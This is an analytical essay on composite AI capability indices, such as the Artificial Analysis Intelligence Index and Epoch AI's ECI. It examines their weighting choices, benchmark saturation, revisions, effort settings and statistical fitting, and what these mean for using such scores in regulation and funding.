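# Composite AI capability indices as inputs to AI policy

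## What a composite capability index is and how policy could use one

A composite AI capability index is a single number that sums up how well an AI model performs on several tests. The organisation that publishes it, the index maker, picks the tests, runs them or collects others' reported results, combines the results by a fixed rule, and ranks the leading models by their scores. Two prominent examples are the Intelligence Index, for which the company Artificial Analysis sets the test weights itself, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research group Epoch AI fits a statistical model to scores from 41 tests.

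Both makers are outside the laboratories whose models they rank, and both condense many technical results into something a minister can read off a chart. Regulators, and AI companies writing their own safety rules, therefore have an obvious reason to want these numbers. Whether they should rely on them depends a good deal on what they use the numbers to decide. A ranking that is fine for a briefing paper may be far too fragile to determine which company has to meet a legal duty or gets public money.

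### Benchmarks and how they wear out

The tests in an index are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, distinguish between scoring a model and measuring it. If one model gets 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another gets 84%, concluding that the first is more capable requires knowing what the exam measures, whether that is one ability or several, whether other questions from the same fields would rank the models the same way, and how much of the two-point gap is noise. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces noise and the influence of the particular questions chosen, but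 does little to establish which ability or abilities the average measures.

The more pressing reason for combining benchmarks is that individual benchmarks saturate. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They computed $S = e^{-(\Delta/SE)^2}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of that gap. $S$ approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, $S$ was 0.7 or higher, which they class as high saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant.

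The figure of 29, or "nearly half", depends on a modelling choice. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 90%, $S$ is 0.95 when the test is counted as 20 questions and about 0.38 when it is counted as 400. When they switched to full counts for all 60 benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. It still seems safe to say that many benchmarks are becoming less able to distinguish between the top models.

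Saturation can also be good news, if models have really mastered the task. It is often hard to tell whether they have, partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant software projects during training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct repairs. The usual remedy for contamination is a private test set, which model developers never see. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, but they had only four private ones to examine. Such a result would not be surprising, because keeping a test private prevents models from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the task.

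A composite index avoids saturation by adding harder benchmarks as older ones stop distinguishing the leading models. Because many models have scores on both the older and the harder benchmarks, the index's developers can place a model from three years ago and one from last week on the same scale.

### Building the number

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on economic policy, is the standard guide to building composite indices. It was written for indices that compare countries, for instance on competitiveness or technological achievement, but its steps apply to AI models almost unchanged.

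First the maker chooses the components. The handbook advises starting from a definition of what is to be measured rather than from whatever data are available, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". There is no agreed definition of general AI capability, so in practice an index of it measures whatever its benchmarks have in common. Next the maker runs the tests or collects existing results. Running the tests is expensive but keeps conditions the same for every model. Existing results have gaps, and differences in how the tests were set up can change scores on their own.

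The next step is normalisation, which converts results on different scales to a single scale. A common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest score on a benchmark from each score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so that every benchmark runs from 0 to 1. The maker then gives each benchmark a weight, which is its share of the index, and aggregates the scores, usually by taking a weighted average.

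These choices can strongly affect a composite index. In a toy example, Model A scores 80 in coding and 40 in science, while Model B scores 55 in coding and 62 in science.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 58.5 | A |
| Average, 40% coding and 60% science | 56 | 59.2 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 56.6 | 58.4 | B |
| Min-max first, then average with equal weights | 58.3 | 74.2 | B |

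Both models have the same scores in every row. With a plain weighted average, A leads when coding counts for more than about 47% of the index, and B leads below that. The third row keeps the weights equal but multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. This penalises uneven scores, so A's strength in coding no longer fully makes up for its weakness in science. The last row assumes that, across all the models on the list, coding scores run from 20 to 80 and science scores only from 35 to 65. Min-max scaling stretches the narrower range, so a point in science moves the index twice as much as a point in coding, even though the maker could truthfully describe the weights as equal.

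The OECD and the European Commission call weights "value judgements" whatever method produces them, including equal weighting, which most composite indicators use. An index with six coding tests and two science tests, all weighted equally, is three-quarters a coding index. Overlap between tests has a similar effect. If two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same way, the index counts the same ability twice.

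*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, that averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Two of the six, a reasoning test and a knowledge test, had a rank correlation of 0.96, and the whole set behaved like roughly two independent measurements. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights, the top-ranked model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 models ranked first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top-ranked model still changed in 12% of the draws. Dropping the redundant knowledge test moved the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. The overall leader ranked 441st in mathematics. After searching through possible subsets of the benchmarks, Sha and Zhao concluded that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

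When a ranking has thousands of entrants, many of them close together, first place is bound to be unstable, but some composites are more stable. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run an online shop, combines business results, reliability and continuity with weights of 70, 20 and 10%. The top four models and the bottom one keep their ranks under two other weightings, one that doubles reliability's share and one that counts only business results. Only two models in the middle, 1.4 points apart on a 100-point scale, trade places.

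The OECD and the European Commission advise every index maker to test its rankings before publishing by varying the components, normalisation, weights and aggregation method, and to report each rank with the range over which it moves. For users of the index, the range matters at least as much as the rank. A first place that never drops below second is a very different finding from one that can drop to ninth, but a league table without ranges shows both simply as first.

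The last step is revision, which AI indices need far more often than country indices do. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) contains an unusually explicit rule for this. When the five most capable models at the time average above 90% on a benchmark, the index drops that benchmark at the next annual update. The old and new versions of the index run side by side for 90 days, and the overlap is used to link the two series, much as statisticians link consumer price indices when the shopping basket changes. Without such a link, a score of 60 before the revision and a score of 60 after it may describe quite different models, so the meaning of a regulation that refers to a score of 60 could change.

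### One number or several scales

According to the 2008 handbook, statisticians have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators into one index. "Aggregators" value a single summary figure because it captures attention, while "non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary.

The OECD took the second course for AI. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025, consist of nine separate scales. They cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking); memory, knowledge and learning; vision; robotic intelligence; and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (level 5). According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the OECD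 tied the scales to human abilities because benchmark results mean little to people outside a small technical circle. For example, OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on a test called MMLU-Pro, but policymakers could not tell from that score what to expect for jobs or schools.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 on four of its nine scales and level 2 on the other five. The average, 2.4, does not describe any actual system, and it hides the differences between the systems behind the ratings. Large language models had the top rating on the language scale, while AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, had it on creativity. The manipulation rating describes robotic arms in factories. On problem solving, the OECD rated old-fashioned rule-based programs one level above language models.

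The separate scales have drawbacks too. They rate the state of the art as a whole, so they cannot rank one company's model against another's. Formal tests of abilities such as creativity and social interaction are scarce, and the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that expert judgement fills the gaps. The scales are also slower to update than a composite index, whose maker can add a new model within days. The ratings describe systems of November 2024, when GPT-4o was among the best language models, and the OECD scheduled the first update for the beginning of 2026. Developers have since released several generations of far stronger models.

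How much a single number loses depends on how closely the components move together. Sha and Zhao show that if two benchmarks have correlation $\rho$, no weighted average of them can correlate with both more strongly than $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. For their near-duplicate pair the maximum is 0.99, so averaging loses almost nothing. Among 188 mostly well-known models, however, a mathematics test and a multi-step reasoning test had a correlation of −0.64, which lowers the maximum to 0.42. Across all 4,576 models the same two tests correlated positively, at about 0.5, largely because bigger models do better at everything. A single number is therefore decent for telling weak models from strong ones but poor for choosing among models of similar strength, which is what policy on frontier models mostly has to do.

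The OECD also uses aggregation. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the nine scales with what each occupation demands and condenses the result into a "gap" index. The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026) is a composite that compares countries' AI capacities. In both cases the purpose came first, so the weighting could be judged against it.

### Four degrees of reliance

Regulators already rely on benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that benchmark-based assessments are increasingly used to decide compliance, risk categories and permission to deploy, and points out that a system may pass a saturated test while posing risks that the result does not reflect. Policies can rely on a score in very different ways, and it helps to sort these by what happens when the score is wrong.

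In its least consequential use, an index is background information that an official reads alongside other evidence, and no decision is based on the number alone. If the index ranks two models in the wrong order, the result is a misleading sentence in a briefing. This is close to the role that the OECD and the European Commission had in mind when they called composite indicators "a means of initiating discussion and stimulating public interest".

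An index can also trigger closer examination, with a high score or a sudden jump obliging somebody to investigate, perhaps by running their own tests. A false alarm takes up some staff time, but a miss is worse because nobody investigates, and averages are prone to misses. For example, an agency worried about coding ability would want to examine model A, with its score of 80, but the 40/60 weighting gives A the lower index score of the two models.

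In a third arrangement, the index is one of several scored criteria, as in a competition for a grant or contract. If the index carries 30 of 100 points and the organisers convert scores proportionally, A's lead of 1.5 under equal weights is worth 0.45 of a point, which will matter only in a very close competition. If they instead award 30 points for first place and 20 for second, the same lead is worth 10 points. The conversion rule can affect who wins more than the index does, although it is usually less conspicuous.

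Policy relies most heavily on an index when a score alone triggers a legal, budgetary or safety consequence, much as some existing laws attach duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. If the threshold is 59, only model A crosses it with equal weights, and only model B crosses it with 40/60 weights. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which developer the law applies to, and because the trigger is automatic, no official has occasion to notice that the difference between the two scores is smaller than the error in them.

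Relying more heavily on an index also changes the score itself. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's essay on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), gave Goodhart's law its familiar general form, that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the main ways this happens to AI benchmarks: training on data that includes the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning models to the tastes of the people who rate them. All of these are forms of gaming, which raises a score without raising the ability behind it, and developers have more reason to game a score when more depends on it. An index that has tracked ability well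 for years as background information may therefore stop tracking it soon after a ministry ties funding to it. Where a high score brings duties instead of money, the incentive reverses, and a developer does best by scoring just below the threshold.

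## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: weights chosen by a company

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, all run by Artificial Analysis itself. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, current since November 2026. The benchmarks fall into four categories, each weighted at 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Score |
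|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | Rating from comparisons with other models' work on simulated office projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Share of objectives completed in simulated business apps, with zero for a task if the model breaks a safety rule |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Share of answers about long documents that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Quality of changes to real open-source software, with zero for any serious fault |
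| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Share of command-line tasks that pass every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | Share of scientific computing tasks that pass every test |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | Share of research-level physics problems solved |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | Accuracy on factual questions (10%) and how rarely the model answers wrongly instead of declining (5%) |
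| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | Share of difficult academic questions answered correctly |

The tests are mostly in English and mostly text. Artificial Analysis assesses safety separately, with a Safety Index launched on 1 December 2026 that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Some single tasks carry a lot of weight. One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions, and a model that solves five more of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks gains a full point. Very different profiles can also produce the same total. Mistral Large 4, for example, has an index score of 26.0. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, recomputed its category scores and got 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general.

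### Turning a rating into points

Eight of the nine benchmarks produce percentages, which go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number computed from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, so the company has to convert it. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. When version 5 came out, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led this benchmark with an Elo of 1812:

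$$\frac{1812-500}{2000}=0.656$$

At a weight of 15%, that adds about 9.8 points to the model's index score. The reference model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, has a fixed rating of 1000, which adds 3.75 points to its score.

The 500 and the 2,000 are also choices, and they affect how much the benchmark counts in practice. If the scale ended at an Elo of 2000 instead of 2500, Sonnet 5.5 would get 13.1 points and GPT-5.5 would get 5. The difference between them would grow from 6.1 points to 8.1, with the official weight still at 15%. Under its methodology, Artificial Analysis may change these parameters as models improve.

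Elo ratings also drift as new competitors join. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating on the day it adds the model, so that old index scores don't change with every new release. Raschka warns that outsiders can't always reproduce an official total from the published component scores, and one reason is that the rating on the public leaderboard can keep changing.

### AI models as judges

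Three AI models judge the AA-Briefcase comparisons: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three developers have models in the ranking, and a judge may favor work that resembles its own. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to guard against this. It draws one judge for each comparison, in balanced proportions, rather than having all three vote, so a biased judge affects about a third of the verdicts.

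Suppose, for illustration, that a judge gave its own maker's model 60% of the comparisons that should split evenly. If it were the only judge, that would raise the model's Elo by about 70 points, or half an index point. With three judges, the gain would shrink to about 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 of an index point. The remaining bias would favour Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over companies with no judge on the panel, such as Meta or the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek.

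But the safeguard covers only AA-Briefcase, which is 15% of the index. A single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and another, GPT-6 Luna, applies the FrontierCode rubric alongside ordinary software tests. Those four benchmarks make up 45% of the index. Favouritism is probably less of a worry here, since these judges mostly check answers against a key or a list of criteria. Test programs or an official grading server score the remaining 40%.

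Grading changes can still move a model's total score by more than the gap between leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 when Anthropic released it in July, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the grading models for three benchmarks and updated the data and grader for a fourth. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* then listed Claude Opus 5 at 63.

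### Nine versions in eleven months

From January to November 2026 the company issued nine versions of the index, four of them in September. These five changed the set of benchmarks:

| Version | Date | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench | Newer versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and the customer-service test τ-Bench |
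| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | 7 September | τ-Bench | AutomationBench-AA, a newer Terminal-Bench |
| 5.0 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, newer versions of HLE, AA-Omniscience and CritPt |

Saturation was the most common reason for removing a test, and models were improving almost as fast as anyone could write new ones. VentureBeat reported that the three tests removed in January had long featured in AI companies' marketing. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a saturated test of instruction-following. The company also raised the weight of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, from 25% to 34% of the index.

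By September the company was also worried that labs would game the index, so when it removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated science exam, it doubled the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. The company also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches. That seems reasonable, but it means the company also decides when to revise the index.

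The effect of the revisions was unusually clear over four days in early September, because OpenAI did not release a better model in that time. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis said OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. Version 4.2 came out the next day and put Astra 4 points ahead. With version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis' changelog dates to 7 September, the lead was 6 points, 53 to 47.

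By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had changed or removed all ten benchmarks in January's version 4.0 of the index. In November, it regraded every model on CritPt for version 5.0.1, after the CritPt team improved the grading. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as Terminal-Bench 4.0 but updated checks, so another revision of the index may be close.

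The main difficulty for a regulator is that the company can change the index within a week. It has good reasons to replace tests that are no longer useful, but doing so would also change the meaning of any law or funding rule that refers only to "the Intelligence Index".

### Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in version 5, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the overall leader by 12 points, compared with 3 points in version 4.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

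Almost all of that change seems to come from the new tests. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, from shortly before the revision, already ranked Opus 5.5 first with 58. If the leader stayed at 58 while the gap grew by 9 points, the best open-weight score must have dropped from about 55 to 46, which new releases can't cause.

This assumes that the 3-point figure dates from after the release of Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gives no date for it, but the figure doesn't fit the launch of version 4.3 on 7 September. The leaders then scored 53, and the six highest scores the company listed all belonged to closed models. The lowest of those six was 47, so the gap would have been at least 6 points.

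New models can have just as large an effect. In June, the best closed model available to the public scored 56 on version 4.1 and the best open-weight models scored 44, a gap of 12 points. A month later, The Decoder reported 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the gap had shrunk to 4. Both comparisons used version 4.1, so the narrowing reflects the models' performance on those tests rather than a change to the index.

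The new tests may have revealed that public tests had inflated the old scores of open-weight models, either through contamination or because developers had practised on similar tasks. The gap may instead come from the greater weight version 5 gives to agentic tasks, at which the leading closed models are especially good. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, mentions both the private questions and the heavier weighting of agentic work. Readers can use the published component scores to check where the gap comes from.

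| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap | Private | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points | No | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points | No | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points | Yes | Yes |

These four benchmarks account for about 11.5 of the 12 points. The other five make up half of the index but add only about half a point in total. This is a net figure, so Kimi's strength on one test may be offsetting weakness on another.

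The gap supports the inflation theory less than the emphasis on private tests would suggest. More than half of it comes from two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. The private tests, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and AA-Omniscience, contribute little even when combined with the two remaining public tests. Still, Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, and a new public test can work much like a private one for a while because developers may have had little chance to prepare for it.

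The agentic theory doesn't fully fit the results either. The widest difference of the four, 31 percentage points, is on HLE-Diamond, an ordinary question-and-answer exam. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is agentic, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%.

All four benchmarks in the table are new or revised in version 5, and the explanation is at least partly that they are harder. For CritPt, the company dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can both solve all 30, their scores would differ by about 9 percentage points on the full set, compared with 16 on the remaining 40. Removing easy questions makes the test better at separating strong models, but it also widens the gap between their scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of different periods,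 because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis). The 3 and the 12 are probably both accurate descriptions of performance on a particular set of tests, but together they don't show a trend.

The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open and which as closed. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October, but had promised to by 4 November. Among models that people could already download, the best score was 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. Google's best model, the closed Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, only 4 points above Kimi, and it scored lower than the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode. So the 12-point gap mostly separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else.

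### How solid is a one-point lead?

At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, with both models on their maximum setting. Artificial Analysis published three component scores for both models at that setting. Opus 5.5 was ahead on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and HLE-Diamond (68% to 64%), and Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%). Astra's largest lead was on CritPt (72% to 61%), but Astra's score came from a lower setting and Opus 5.5's from the maximum, so the two aren't fairly comparable.

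Moving one percentage point of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would reduce Opus 5.5's lead by 0.08 points. Erasing a full one-point lead would take a shift of 12.5 percentage points, leaving FrontierCode with a weight of just 2.5%, so a lead of that size is less sensitive to these two weights than one might expect. But the published scores are rounded, and the true lead could be anything from almost zero to almost 2 points. A shift of 2.5 percentage points would erase a lead of 0.2 points.

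The choice of questions within a benchmark also affects the index. Half of the HLE-Diamond questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, and Opus 5.5 led by 58% to 50% on the knowledge half. If the company had used only the reasoning questions, Opus 5.5's lead on the index would be 0.4 points smaller.

The choice of tests had a much larger effect than any of this. Opus 5.5 led Astra by 5 points on version 4.3.2 of the index, 58 to 53, but by only 1 point on version 5. Sha and Zhao found the same pattern on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

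Artificial Analysis also publishes six indices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering, built mostly from the same benchmarks as its general index. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it comes up in the work of that field. The legal index gives 30% to legal knowledge and nothing to coding, while the engineering index gives 15% to coding. A government choosing a model for its courts would have little reason to use the general index, which gives 25% to coding.

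### One model, many scores

Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort. The trained model is the same in both cases, but the average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. At low effort, Opus 5.5 ranks just below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model that scored 36 at maximum effort.

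The new tests made effort matter more. Claude Sonnet 5.5's range of scores across effort settings grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5, and the range for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. But most of the gain can come from the lower settings. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported AA-Briefcase ratings of 1606 at high effort, 1693 at the next level up and 1720 at maximum. Under the current formula, the 114-point gain from high to maximum adds less than one point to the index.

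Sometimes a score reflects more than one model. Artificial Analysis tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback. This makes sense if the aim is to tell customers what they will get.

The right effort setting depends on the policy's purpose. A safety regulator would want the highest score a model can reach at any price, since that is the best guide to what a determined user could do with it. A ministry buying AI services would want the score it can get within its budget. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort, 3 points below Opus 5.5, but cost about an eighth as much per task. A rule that cites an index score without specifying an effort setting lets whoever reports the score choose the setting.

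### A second index for change over time

The revisions make the Intelligence Index a poor guide to progress, because a chart of its scores would seem to show AI getting worse twice in a year. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 73, according to the newsletter article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that the top score after the January revision was 51, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 in August to 51 in September.

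School test designers solved a similar problem long ago. The blogger datamager, who built an alternative AI index, cites the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its questions change every year, but scores remain comparable across years because the testers adjust for each version's difficulty.

Artificial Analysis launched its own linked scale, the Progress Index, with version 5. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a statistical method that calculates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together. If models that took both an old test and a new one do worse on the new one, the method treats the new test as harder and leaves their estimated ability roughly unchanged. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for charts over time, including those that compare countries or compare open-weight models with closed ones, and keeps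 the Intelligence Index for ranking current models.

A linked scale also helps with models that are never run on the new tests. On 2 November, six days after version 5 launched, Raschka found version 5.0 scores for only 15 of the 87 gallery models that had a page at Artificial Analysis.

The Progress Index would therefore be the better choice for a rule meant to last several years. But trends are more fragile than rankings, even on a linked scale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a similar statistical method to estimate that AI prices, after allowing for improvements in quality, were falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When Zhu left out the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the two versions, but the estimated annual price change moved by 0.49 log points. Removing those benchmarks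 had changed the distances between the models, and both trends and thresholds depend on those distances.

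## The Epoch Capabilities Index: weights fitted by a statistical model

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its main index, while Epoch AI fits the weights of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory (IRT). IRT is a statistical method used in school testing, and it also underlies the Progress Index. Anthropic uses an adapted version of the ECI, and the US government rates Chinese models on its own IRT scale.

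### One scale for models and benchmarks

In the ECI, each model has one number, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{slope}\times(\text{capability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

The capability is the model's ECI score. When capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly.

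Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying this difference by the slope gives 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37 for WeirdML, which corresponds to an expected score of 59%, and 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97 for ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 72%.

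| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The slope partly reflects how the benchmark's makers chose their questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a thousand questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive elsewhere. If the difficulties vary widely, the test covers a wider range of models but is noisier at each level.

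Fitting all models and benchmarks together allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model was tested on both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 40 points apart. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 40 points more capable than the old one.

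Real links between benchmarks are rarely this precise. In an earlier release of the data, Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Both scores are near the flat ends of the curve, where a tiny change in score implies a large change in capability. These scores therefore show that the second test is much harder, but not by how much. Estimating the gap precisely requires scores from many other models and some benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

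Nobody assigns weights in the ECI, but some benchmarks still influence a model's score more than others. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 5 percentage points in a model's benchmark score shifts its implied capability by about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI. Statistical fits weight evidence by the inverse square of its error, so if the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI near 145. A benchmark's influence also varies from model to model. At an ECI of 174, the expected score is 91% on WeirdML but 99.8% on ARC-AGI, which therefore barely distinguishes models at that level.

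### Anchors, intervals and a change of method

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Doubling every difference and halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between the two reference models.

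To get a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Once it qualifies, the fit uses all its results, including those near 0 or 100%. The rule excludes models whose results give little information about their capabilities. It could also delay a score for a very strong new model that comes close to 100% on most of the tests it has taken.

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the formula. The original method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. It used least squares, which searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds and gives one best value for each quantity, but it doesn't directly measure how uncertain those values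 are. For their error bars, Ho and colleagues measured how far they could move one model's capability before the fit got 5% worse, a threshold they chose themselves.

The new method is Bayesian. It starts from a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties, all equally plausible, and finds which combinations are compatible with the observed scores. It also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. This produces thousands of plausible versions of the whole scale. A model's published ECI is its average across these versions, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the assumptions behind the fit are right, the model's true position has a 90% chance of falling within that interval.

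*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. Direct comparison is especially useful when two models' intervals overlap. In the data behind its analysis of the frontier, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The overlap alone doesn't show how likely it is that o3 is ahead. The Bayesian method makes it possible to estimate this by counting how often o3 comes out ahead across all the plausible versions of the scale.

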